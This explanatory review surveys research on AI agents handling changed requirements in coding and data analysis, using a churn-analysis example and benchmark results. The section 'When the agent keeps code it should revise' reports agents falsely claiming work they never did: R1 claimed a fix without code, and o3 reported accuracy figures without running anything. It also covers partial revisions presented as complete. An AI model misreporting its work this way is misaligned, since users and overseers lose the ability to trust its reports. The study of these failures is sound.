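Agents do much worse when requirements arrive after they have started coding. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 software tasks in two versions with the same final tests. Agents received all the requirements at once in the first version, while in the second a simulated user revealed them gradually while reviewing the agent's work. Scores fell from 50.7% in the first version to 26.7% in the second for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 48.0% to 24.7% for GPT-5.5.

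The two results suggest that agents can read about a change of mind fairly easily but have difficulty reworking something half-built. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the gradual conversations were much longer. The simulated user also sometimes forgot to mention a requirement, which accounted for about 12% of the failure reasons Raghavendra and colleagues recorded.

### The same test on a data pipeline

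To adapt the procedure to the shop, a tester would let the agent build the 90-day pipeline up to the trained model and then save its state, including the variables in the Python session as well as the files and the conversation. If the tester restored only the files, the old `labels` would be gone from memory and the agent would have to load or compute them again, which could fix the failure that the test was meant to catch.

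The agent also needs a task in both runs. In the clean run, the user could write, "Add the churn rate by country and finish the report." In the shifted run, the same message would begin, "Count customers as churned after 60 days instead of 90." The clean run should report an overall rate of 30% and the shifted run 42%. The tester would also check the labels, the cut-off date for features and the model's new accuracy score, and confirm that the cleaned orders and the amounts in euros had not changed.

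Prepared solutions are as useful for testing the checks here as they are in software. The old script should pass the clean checks and fail the shifted ones. A correct 60-day pipeline should pass whether it is written in Python or SQL. The script that reloads the saved 90-day labels should fail, and if it passes, the checks are too weak.

Data analysis suits this kind of test better than most software does, because a tester can often change a requirement without making the task harder. For example, calculating churn over 60 days takes the same steps as calculating it over 90. The tester could start half the pairs at 90 days and change to 60, and do the reverse for the other half, so that any small difference in difficulty would cancel out.

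The tester should also record which saved state each run came from. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, shuffled these records while keeping every result the same. This changed 8% to 13% of the conclusions, and the results alone would not have revealed the mix-up.

### What 40 pairs can decide

Suppose a company runs this test on 40 different analyses, with one pair of runs for each. These are invented results.

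| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Fails without it | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

Clean success is 70%, shifted success is 35% and paired success is 30%. The retention rate is 12 out of 28, or 43%. Although the company ran 40 pairs, only the 28 clean successes count towards retention, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 61%. (This is a Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages from small samples.)

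The test is large enough to show that the change does harm. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes McNemar's test as the standard one for paired results like these. It uses only the pairs in which the two runs ended differently, of which there are 18. If the change made no difference, either run in each of these pairs would be equally likely to do better, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur in about one of every 760 such experiments.

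The company can also reject the agent if it requires at least 80% retention before letting an agent revise analyses without close supervision, because the whole interval lies below 80%. But the test can't distinguish a retention rate of 30% from one of 60%. That difference could matter to a company that plans to check every revision anyway and wants to know how much work that will be.

Choosing between two agents is even harder. If a second agent also had 28 clean successes and retained 17, its rate would be 61%, but the five-pair difference between the agents could easily be due to chance. Four times as many pairs with the same proportions would narrow the first agent's interval to between 34% and 52%. Even if an agent retained all 28 successes, its interval would extend down to 88%, so the company couldn't be confident that the agent handles 95% of changes correctly.

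These intervals assume 40 separate analyses. If the company used five analyses and split each one at eight points, pairs from the same analysis would resemble one another and the real uncertainty would be greater. *AgentRewind* reports its main results by task because treating every run as independent makes differences look significant too easily. The same caution applies to SWE-Shift, whose 1,080 pairs per system come from 120 scenarios and 23 starting points. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their main results.

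### Simulated users who change their minds

A fixed message like the shop's is easy to repeat, but it stays the same whatever the agent does. Real users look at a result, object to part of it and answer questions, so some researchers have a second language model play the user.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives this simulated user one of three roles drawn from observations of real coding sessions. The "Mind Changer" reverses the overall goal partway through. The others are an "Expert Nitpicker", who makes small, precise corrections, and a "Vague Requester".

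The simulated user receives the full task and its reference solution, and divides the work into smaller requests. After each reply from the agent, the simulated user sees what changed in the code and writes its next message. Before the agent sees the message, another model checks that it is clear, suits the role and still leads towards solving the original task. If the message fails this check, the simulated user rewrites it.

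That last condition conflicts with the role. The agent must still pass the original tests to succeed, so the Mind Changer can't really ask for a different outcome. Brehme and colleagues describe an example in which the agent has to fix a function in the astronomy library Astropy that gives wrong answers for nested models. The agent makes a small repair. The simulated user then tells it to "completely pivot" and flatten the nested structure, then to move the new code elsewhere, and finally to delete some leftover lines. After five rounds, the agent has fixed the same bug by a different method.

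Its first repair appears to have been the same one-line fix as in the reference solution. If so, an agent that ignored every later message could still have passed. Huang and colleagues would have excluded this scenario, because they require the old answer to fail after the change. In the shop example, it would be like asking the agent to calculate the 90-day rate in SQL instead of Python and then checking only that the answer is 30%.

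The test covered 11 tasks and used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model. The agent solved four tasks with the Mind Changer and three when it received the whole task at once. It solved two tasks both ways, two only with the Mind Changer and one only without it. A difference of one task is very weak evidence of any effect, and the simulated user may have helped by breaking the work into steps, a possibility that Brehme and colleagues raise.

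Regressions occurred in four tasks with the Mind Changer, compared with two without it. On one Django task, the agent succeeded when it received everything at once. With the Mind Changer, it still fixed the bug but broke 17 tests that had passed before. Brehme and colleagues conclude that changing requirements lead to more regressions, but this conclusion rests on a difference of two tasks. The runs were also separate from the start, so chance differences before the change of mind could have contributed. They have not yet compared the simulated conversations directly with real users' conversations.

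The choice of simulated user can affect scores as much as the choice of agent. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of their tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. In a matched test, testers could avoid much of this variation by sending the change as a fixed message, using the simulated user only to answer the agent's questions, and keeping that user's model and instructions the same in both runs.

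## Telling the agent what has changed

A user who wants 60 days instead of 90 can type "use 60 days" into the open conversation. The user can also start a new conversation, either with the existing files or in an empty folder, and describe the whole analysis again with the 60-day figure. The requirements are the same in each case, but the agent works from different text and files.

Much of the evidence on this choice comes from models answering short questions in a chat, without files or a code session, and most of the rest comes from software agents. The only data work in the main experiments is writing single database queries.

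### One message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) started with tasks that fit in one message. In one of them, the model has to work out when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. They cut each task into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the goal, and each of the others adds a detail, such as how fast the snowballs melt. A simulated user reveals at most one shard per message, and the model can attempt an answer at any point.

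Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the shards were given over a conversation. It dropped even in two-turn conversations. Splitting up a task might garble it, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the shards at once as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the rewording didn't cause the failure.

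The models' best attempts at a task got only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models guessing at missing details, answering too early, and relying on those early answers.

Users never withdraw anything in these conversations, so every message after the first extends or clarifies what they have already said. Chen and colleagues used the same method but also had users change their minds.

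### Proposing a change and settling it

Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, uses 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Of these, 107 are database queries, and the rest are arithmetic problems, short programs and calls to software tools. The simulated user again reveals each task piece by piece. In the unchanged version, the conversation runs to its end. In the neutral version, the user asks two questions about one requirement without changing it. In the other two, the user proposes a new value for that requirement, then either accepts or rejects it in the next message.

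In one database task, the model must find the cities with more than one employee under 30. The proposed change raises the age limit to 32, which adds Bristol to a result that contained only Bath. Chen and colleagues ran the original and changed queries in advance and discarded any change that left the result the same, so a model could not pass by ignoring an accepted change.

They also put the same content into single messages, one of which states the revised task as if the user had wanted 32 all along. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across eight models.

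| What the user says | One message, all tasks | One message, databases | Conversation, all tasks | Conversation, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7 | 91.5 | 55.4 | 38.7 |
| Original task and two neutral questions | – | – | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| Original task, then an accepted change | 85.1 | 87.6 | 49.9 | 36.7 |
| Original task, then a rejected change | 84.2 | 81.0 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
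| Revised task, stated directly | 90.9 | 90.7 | – | – |

Most of the loss came from spreading the original task over several messages, which lowered accuracy by 36 points overall and by 53 points on database queries. In conversation, an accepted change lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 points overall but only 2 points on databases, while a rejected change lowered it by about 8 points overall and 7 on databases. The revised tasks were not much harder in themselves, since models scored almost as well on them as on the originals when the user stated them directly.

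Some of the loss after a change may come from having two more messages. Neutral questions alone lowered the overall average by 4.4 points, and about two-thirds of that drop came from the programming tasks. Compared with the neutral version, scores were 1.1 points lower after an accepted change and 3.6 points lower after a rejected one.

The 53-point drop on databases looks suspicious. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each got 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right in the unchanged conversation. Models of such different sizes would not normally get such similar scores. Perhaps the conversations or the scoring made many of the queries almost impossible to get right, in which case the drop overstates how much trouble models have with conversations about data.

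The comparison between single messages comes closest to testing the effect of wording. Models were right 90.9% of the time when the user stated the revised task directly, and 85.1% of the time when the message gave the original task, proposed a change and accepted it. The gap on databases was 3 percentage points. However, Wu and colleagues found almost no average difference of this kind when they tested coding agents in SpecPath, so the benefit of direct wording may depend on the model and the task.

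The effect of a user rejecting a change depends on the model. On database queries in a single message, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each lost about 35 points after a rejected proposal. The other six models lost 2 points on average.

### Using a requirement that no longer applies

In one arithmetic task, Greta receives $2,400, puts half into her retirement savings and spends 20% on her car. The user proposed raising the car spending to 21% and then approved the change. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and answered $720 instead of $696. GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite mistake in a question about wages, using a pay rate that the user had proposed and then rejected.

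Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, or treating something as a current requirement because it appears in the conversation. To see how common it was, they took answers that were right in the unchanged conversation but wrong after a change, and searched them for the requirement that did not apply. The rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors after an acceptance.

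These figures are weaker evidence than the two examples. The search covered the whole response, including explanations and code comments, so it would count a model that wrote "changed from 20% to 21%" and then made an unrelated mistake. Chen and colleagues don't report how often correct answers also mention the old value. 69% of the new errors after an accepted change contained no trace of the old requirement, so something else must explain many of them.

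In a test of four models, accuracy fell by 21 points when the user proposed and rejected four different values, compared with 8 points when the user asked four rounds of neutral questions. Four rounds of questions after an accepted change lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points.

For the shop, this suggests that a user who considers 30, 45 and 75 days in the conversation before settling on 60 makes the agent's job harder. An analyst often needs to try several definitions, but can then send the final one in a new message or a new conversation.

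### Training models to follow the active requirement

Chen and colleagues also propose a training method, Intent-OPSD, that makes use of the models' better performance when the task comes in a single message. It starts with two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy stays fixed and receives only the current task, stated in full. The "student" copy receives the whole conversation and learns to answer as the teacher would. If the user has accepted a change from four bags of onions to two, the teacher receives a problem about two bags, while the student receives both numbers and the user's decision.

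The student writes an answer one token at a time. At each position, both copies assign a probability to every token that could come next, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. For an answer of *n* tokens, the quantity to reduce is

loss = (1/*n*) × the sum of JS(student, teacher) over all *n* positions

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. The training gives equal weight to unchanged, neutral, rejected and accepted versions. It uses only tasks that the teacher can solve both before and after the change.

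Across four models, the method raised average accuracy in conversation from 40.3% to 51.1%. On database queries, the average rose from 31% to 43%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's correct answers, reached 47.4% overall.

However, the largest gain, 13 points, came in conversations without any change or extra questions. Accuracy rose by 10 points after an accepted change and by 7 after a rejected one, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on rejected changes. The method therefore seems to make models better at conversations in general, and only partly better at tracking changes of mind. It is also a remedy for developers, because a company that rents access to an agent usually can't retrain it. The four models tested are also much smaller than the ones behind the leading agents.

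### Why two software studies disagree

Studies disagree on whether agents do best when they get the whole task at the start, as we would expect if models do badly when a task arrives in pieces. Raghavendra and colleagues found in SWE-INTERACT that gradual disclosure roughly halved the success of the strongest agents. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*.

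Feng and colleagues' benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 code repositories, and each task builds one feature in two to eight stages. In one task, on the drawing program Excalidraw, the agent first builds a menu for adding connected shapes. Later requests ask for connecting lines that reroute when someone drags a shape, and then for blur effects. The team ran 12 models on every task under three conditions, with the same harness and final tests. Agents succeeded 40.3% of the time when they got all the requirements upfront, 51.6% when requests came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases are 6 to 19 points and 8 to 17 points.

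| | FeatureLoop | SWE-INTERACT |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | a request for the first stage | deliberately vague |
| Later requirements | test program sends whatever is still missing | simulated user raises them while reviewing the code |
| Basis for corrections | results of running the tests | reading the code |
| Who ends the work | test program, after the last stage | agent, by submitting |
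| Success with everything upfront | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| Success in stages, without corrections | 51.6% | – |
| Success in stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 20.4% |

The SWE-INTERACT percentages are averages of five models. The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different models, so the results are best compared within each column.

Agents in FeatureLoop reliably get the information they need. Before each new stage, the test program checks which of that stage's requirements the code already meets and requests the rest. Reviewers also confirmed that the requests matched the tests. In SWE-INTERACT, the agent can submit before the user has mentioned everything, and Kimi K2.6 usually did so after the first correction. Sometimes the user never mentions a detail. In one task, the agent failed only because the user hadn't mentioned that a function needed a built-in list of permitted websites,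 which the final tests required.

Slow disclosure explains only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a plainer simulated user who gave the requirements when the agent asked for them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the original written instructions, 29.3% with this user, and 22.7% with the usual, more demanding one. Even the plainer user may have lowered the score, possibly because retelling a specification loses exact names and defaults that the tests depend on. People who describe an analysis from memory could easily leave out the same details.

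The budgets also differ. In FeatureLoop, an agent gets one session when it has everything upfront, but a further full response for each new request. Average token use per run rose from 6.9 million with everything upfront to 12.1 million in stages and 17.8 million with corrections. Some of the improvement may come from these extra chances to work on the code. To test this, researchers would have to give the upfront agent the same number of further turns, perhaps by telling it each time to check its work. More work doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Claude Opus 4.8 took more than three times as many steps in SWE-INTERACT's conversations and still did worse.

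The feedback in FeatureLoop is unusually good. Each correction describes up to two problems the scoring tests have just found, in terms of what a user would see, such as a line that doesn't move when someone drags the shape. The agent can receive two corrections per stage. SWE-INTERACT's simulated user can search and read the agent's files but can't run the code and doesn't know what the tests check. Someone at the shop who counts the churned customers directly from the order table is giving feedback like FeatureLoop's, while reading through the script and saying it looks fine is closer to SWE-INTERACT's.

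Scoring probably explains less, because each benchmark scores the finished code by the same standard whether the requirements arrived all at once or in stages. But Feng and colleagues wrote their tests for requirements that arrive in stages, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues adapted tasks and tests that other researchers had designed for a single complete specification.

So giving an agent work in stages can go well if the user eventually states every requirement and reports failures accurately. But neither result shows what happens when a requirement changes from 90 days to 60, and none of the tasks is a data analysis. Requirements in FeatureLoop only accumulate, and in SWE-INTERACT the user mostly reveals details of a goal that stays the same.

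### How far corrections help

Even FeatureLoop's accurate corrections often failed. Of the 732 runs with corrections available, 369 succeeded without needing any. The other 363 received at least one correction, and only 100 of them succeeded.

Feng and colleagues count a stage as failed if any requirement introduced so far isn't met. Agents failed 733 stages on their first response, and 113 of these (15.4%) passed within two corrections. The first correction repaired 95, and the second repaired 18 of the remaining 638 (3%).

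The 15.4% recovery rate is a little misleading because one lasting fault can make several stages in a row fail. Nearly half of the failed stages came from nine TypeScript tasks, where agents recovered only 4% of the time, compared with 26% in all the other tasks. Each correction also mentions at most two problems, so an agent could fix everything it mentions and still fail the stage.

Agents also failed requirements they had passed earlier. The tests rechecked a previously passed requirement at a later stage in 642 cases, and it failed in 73 of them (11.4%). GPT-6 Astra still met all 57 of its previously passed requirements, while Grok 4.6 failed 13 of 46.

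In three-quarters of the failed runs, the agent either did not test what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, one agent tested an internal routine for merging data while the live service kept using the old code. An agent at the shop could make the same mistake by testing a new 60-day function on its own while the report still loads the saved 90-day labels. A user who reports the problem should therefore name the visible result ("the report still shows 30%") and ask the agent to check it after the repair.

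### Continue, restate or start again

Continuing the conversation usually makes sense for an extension or a what-if, because the agent already has the relevant tables and the user has little to repeat. Starting a new conversation makes more sense when the old one contains several abandoned definitions.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to favour restating the whole task when it changes. Models were right 91% of the time when one message gave the revised task directly, and 50% when they had to follow a conversation in which a change was accepted. But those models had no half-finished analysis to understand. Huang and colleagues' software agents did, and replacing the old conversation with a description of the current state helped them only a little.

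Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that their method, which reconstructs the user's instruction from the conversation, substantially reduces the loss. A user can do something similar manually by asking the agent to list every current requirement, correcting the list, and starting a new conversation from the corrected list.

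The user can also restate everything within the same conversation. Laban and colleagues designed one version in which the user repeats all the details in a final message, and another in which every message repeats everything so far. Someone who has changed a requirement would need to adapt either version, because repeating every earlier message would bring back the 90-day rule.

The main danger of restating is leaving something out. If the shop's user corrected the treatment of refunds midway through the first conversation but forgets to include that correction in the new specification, the agent may undo it. The exact wording of a filter or a date can be lost in the same way.

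A new conversation doesn't remove the saved 90-day labels from the disk or a running Python session either, so the user or the agent still has to do that.

Rewriting the code in an empty folder removes these leftovers, but the agent must repeat work that was correct, and it could get the currency conversion wrong this time. None of these studies compares revising with rebuilding after the same changed requirement. DAComp includes both kinds of work but uses different tasks for each.

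For the shop, it makes sense to keep the cleaned orders and rebuild everything from the labels onwards, because the code is short and nearly all of it after that point depends on the definition of churn. A complete restart makes more sense if nobody can tell which files depend on the old rule. It may also be worth trying after two accurate corrections have failed, since a second correction rarely worked in FeatureLoop, but the remaining problems may be just as hard for an agent that starts afresh.

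### A change notice for the churn analysis

If the user continues the conversation, the message could read:

> The definition of churn has changed. From now on, count a customer as churned after 60 days without a purchase, counting back from 30 June. This replaces the 90-day rule. Recompute the labels directly from the cleaned orders, not from a saved file. Move the cut-off date for features from 1 April to 1 May, rebuild the features, retrain the model, and update its accuracy score and every figure in the report that depends on these changes. Keep the removal of duplicate orders, the conversion to euros, and all my other instructions. Before you edit anything, tell me if something else depends on the old rule. When you finish, open the report and check that its churn rate matches a fresh count from the cleaned orders.

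The notice includes a question about other dependencies because the user may not know that the features have a cut-off date or that the agent saved the labels. A shorter notice with only the two rules and that question would still be useful. Asking it doesn't replace checking the result, though, because the user has no reason to notice if the agent's answer leaves out the cut-off date.

In a new conversation, the user should put the 60-day rule in the full specification without explaining how it replaced the 90-day rule. The user should mention the old rule only to warn the agent about the files, for example "the saved labels and model were made with a 90-day definition and are out of date."

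Chen and colleagues tested the advice to state the final requirement directly. Their single-message results support it, but only for short tasks, and the benefit was smaller on database queries. Like Laban and colleagues, they found that models do better with the whole task in one message. Huang and colleagues tested a warning about a change on software tasks, but they also described the current state and removed the old conversation, so the benefit of the warning alone is unknown. The evidence for naming visible results is indirect, because FeatureLoop's corrections named them but were never compared with vaguer ones.

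None of these studies tested listing what to recompute and what to keep, or asking the agent to look for other dependencies. Those suggestions follow from how the shop's pipeline works. A company could test them with the matched runs described earlier by sending "use 60 days" in one run and the full notice in the other.

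## When the agent keeps code it should revise

An agent can leave the shop's 90-day labels in place even after being told clearly that the requirements have changed. It can do this in four ways, and the user has to look in different places to recognize each one.

### Four behaviours

In an open refusal, the agent says it won't make the change. When it ignores the request, it works on something else, such as the churn rate by country, and never mentions the 60-day rule. In a partial revision, it changes some of the affected work and leaves the rest. In a false claim, it reports a revision it didn't make.

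| Behaviour | Code and saved files | Report | Agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | `churn_days` is still 90 | 30%, labelled as 90 days | "I have kept the 90-day definition because…" |
| Ignored request | `churn_days` is still 90 | 30%, labelled as 90 days | describes other work |
| Partial revision | `churn_days` is 60, but the label file is old | 30%, labelled as 60 days | "I changed the definition to 60 days" |
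| False claim | no code has run since the request | unchanged | "I retrained the model, and churn is now 41%" |

An agent that openly refuses a request can leave the same files as one that ignores it, so the user can tell which happened only from the agent's message. The agent may sound equally confident whether it revised part of the work or falsely claims to have revised it, so the user needs the record of what code ran to tell the difference. An agent can also do both in one reply, for example by recomputing the labels but falsely claiming to have retrained the model.

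An ignored request is fairly easy to notice because the report still shows 90 days. A partial revision is harder to notice because the wrong number appears under a correct heading.

### Early evidence from IDA-Bench

IDA-Bench, from May 2025, contains examples of several of these behaviours in data analysis. Li and colleagues made 25 tasks from Kaggle notebooks and tested six models on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user, introducing the main decisions behind the original notebook, such as which features to build, as the work went on. To succeed, the agent had to produce a file of predictions that scored at least as well as the notebook's.

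The last column also counts near misses, where the agent's score was below the notebook's by less than 5% of the gap between the notebook's score and a perfect one.

| Model | Valid file (%) | Matched the notebook (%) | Matched or nearly matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 40 | 64 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 40 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 40 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 24 | 56 |
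| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 12 | 32 |
| o3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Three models tied for the best rate, 40%, which is 10 of the 25 tasks. Many of their failures were narrow.

These percentages don't measure failure to revise, because an agent could fail a task by misspelling a column name, and most of the user's messages added guidance without replacing anything. The user was also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues had another model check the messages sent to Claude 3.7, and it found five cases in which the user proposed a different learning algorithm from the one in the notebook. An agent that obeyed might have lost points. The six models are several generations old, so the transcripts are more useful than the scores.

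### A closer look at the transcripts

In one task, Claude 3.7 had to identify who wrote short texts. The user suggested using singular value decomposition, a way of compressing many features into a few, and applying it separately to word-based and character-based features. Li and colleagues describe Claude as dismissing this advice and submitting results from an earlier model.

The transcript is more favourable to Claude. It called the suggestion excellent, wrote the code and measured an accuracy of 76.8%. Its earlier approach had done better, so it went back to that and told the user that SVD was "not effective for this task". The test was flawed because Claude compressed the features to 300 components, while the correct implementation used 20. The user had only asked, "Would you like to try this approach?", and Claude tried it and reported the result openly. It should have said that one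 setting had failed and asked whether to try others.

DeepSeek-R1's case is closer to a failure to revise. Asked to predict the range of electric vehicles, R1 first gave every vehicle the median range from the training data. The user later asked it to look at price and model year, because newer and more expensive cars tend to go further. R1's final code gave each battery-powered car the median for its model year, with a fixed value of 215 for years without data. It left out price and never trained a model. The revision was only partial, although R1 called it an "updated prediction strategy" in the code.

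In another task, the user noticed that the column to be predicted was among the features and asked R1 to remove it. R1 replied that it had fixed the problem and created a new file, but it had written no code in that reply. On a weather task, o3 reported 87% accuracy and a full table of right and wrong predictions without having run any code in the whole conversation. The simulated user saw only the agents' summaries, so it couldn't have caught either false claim.

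### The influence of earlier answers

Li and colleagues suggest that agents such as R1 commit to a simple method too early and then stick to it. A transcript can't establish this, because R1 might have chosen medians in the last round even if it hadn't used them in the first. To find out, a researcher has to change the earlier work and keep everything else the same.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered short questions, received advice, and then answered again. They changed their answers 17% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33% of the time when the researchers hid it. None of these models had code or files to revise.

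Agents may keep to their earlier work whether or not it is good. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models kept to their previous reasoning about as strongly when it was poor as when it was sound. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents started a maze from the same position but with different examples of earlier moves in their conversation, and those given bad examples explored less efficiently. The researchers suggest this happens because models are good at learning from examples in a prompt and treat their own past actions as more examples to copy.

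This could explain why an agent that wrote a 90-day pipeline writes its next code the same way. But it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the old conversation helped Huang and colleagues' software agents only a little.

### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools. All three groups could do the same job, but only one worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. In a run of 90 requests, the working group could change after requests 15, 40 and 65 without the agent being told.

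At the second and third of these points, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: with the same working group, with one that had worked earlier, and with one that had never worked before. The table gives the percentage of requests that agents completed after the second point, from 16 runs per model.

| Model | No change | Back to an earlier group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
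| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Every model did worst when it had to find a new group. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit to one group early in the run and keep it, so its runs went either very well or very badly. GPT-5.5 usually called several groups at once, which wasted calls, but one of the groups normally worked.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The main score for this experiment multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change:

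Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

Φ is 0.25 if half of an agent's calls go to the working group after each of two changes. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average Φ from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models improved little, from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini.

GPT-5.5 already completed most requests without the instruction, so much of its gain came from making fewer unnecessary calls. DeepSeek's gain probably matters more. Without the instruction, DeepSeek missed the working group entirely in 36% of its turns after a change to a new group, and with the instruction it never did.

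The test is useful because it separates the effect of a change from the effect of a long session, but a change of tools differs from a changed requirement in two ways. The shop's user announces the 60-day rule, which should make it easier to follow. But a broken tool returns a failure message and the old label file doesn't, so an instruction to switch after a failure would never apply to the file.

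### Ignored evidence

An agent could also fail to revise because it doesn't use its own code's output. In the shop example, it would print the 60-day rate, see 30% again, and continue without revising the code.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents respond to evidence in scientific tasks ranging from running simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. In 68% of the runs they analyzed, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised one because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, as much of the work in a data pipeline does.

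The 68% figure warrants some caution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, it counts any run in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, and an agent has many chances to do so in a long run. Some of the ignored results may not have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run and was also one of the three models tested. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, are also old.

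Ríos-García and colleagues also tested how earlier work influences agents by starting them with steps from another run. In procedural tasks, such as training a model to predict a property of a material, steps from a failed run barely changed the success rate, while one or two steps from a successful run improved it. These agents didn't simply copy earlier steps, as the maze agents seemed to. Perhaps the first steps of a failed run are often fine and the mistake comes later.

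### Prior knowledge against the data

The most direct experiment on data analysis suggests a different cause. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record which genes are active in individual cells. They edited the data so that a different answer became correct, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, and ran the agents from scratch on each version.

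The agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all, so they already knew most of the answers. When the data was reversed to support a new answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. Newer and stronger models weren't better at following the reversed data. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 59% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 72% of the time.

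Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The data contained the same evidence, but the agents could no longer recall facts about the genes. They followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. This is good evidence that the agents could do the analysis and that prior knowledge often overrode it, although removing the names may have removed other clues.

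Every run started fresh, so the agents had no earlier work of their own to preserve. A shop's agent could be influenced by both its earlier code and its training data. If most of the churn analyses in its training data used 90 days, it might return to 90 even in a new conversation. None of these studies tested this, and a user's explicit instruction may be harder to override than a pattern in a dataset.

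Sometimes the agents noticed the problem but answered as before. In another version, Zhang and Li removed the evidence. In 35% of those runs, the Claude agents said that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those cases they still gave the original answer. One agent noted that the gene it needed was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this, and adding an "insufficient data" option cut such answers by more than half. A user can offer a similar option by telling the agent that "I couldn't update this" is an acceptable reply.

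### Instructions and small edits

An agent's standing instructions may also tell it to leave old work alone. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives sample money-saving instructions that tell the agent to read each file only once per session unless the file has changed, and in some cases to trust its earlier analysis instead of checking again. The switch to 60 days changes what the shop's label file means but not the file itself, so an agent that followed the first rule would have no reason to reread it.

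In software experiments, such instructions can strongly affect what agents do. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the existing code in about 4% of their choices, and adding one sentence raised this to 91%.

That sentence helps when the code is right and the instructions are out of date. After a requirement changes, it could do harm, because the existing code needs to change. The shop's user should also check whether the project's instruction file still defines churn as 90 days. If it does, the agent may go back to that definition in a later session.

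Agents may not prefer small edits in general, and in two studies they were, if anything, too ready to make changes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents repairing code typically changed about 9% more lines than human developers did outside test files, and around 11% of the agents' separate changes were unnecessary. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents given code that somebody had already fixed still edited it in 35% to 65% of cases.

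The same researchers told agents to either fix the code or leave it alone. This reduced unnecessary edits, but on some code that was still wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made an edit only 19% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini only 6%. So an instruction meant to protect good work can also make an agent leave outdated work in place. Both studies concern bug fixes, which usually require changes in only a few places. Replacing a definition throughout a data pipeline is a different task, and an agent could edit too much in one file while missing another.

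### Passing checks

An agent may also leave code alone because its checks still pass, as simple checks on the shop's old labels would.

None of these experiments varied the checks alone, but Zhang and Li show how a score can favour the old answer. Their benchmark's official scoring still counted the original answer as correct after they had reversed the data, so nearly nine times out of ten, an agent that followed the new data scored lower than one that ignored it. Two language models acting as judges made the same mistake. Training agents on such scores would reward them for not revising, though Zhang and Li didn't train any.

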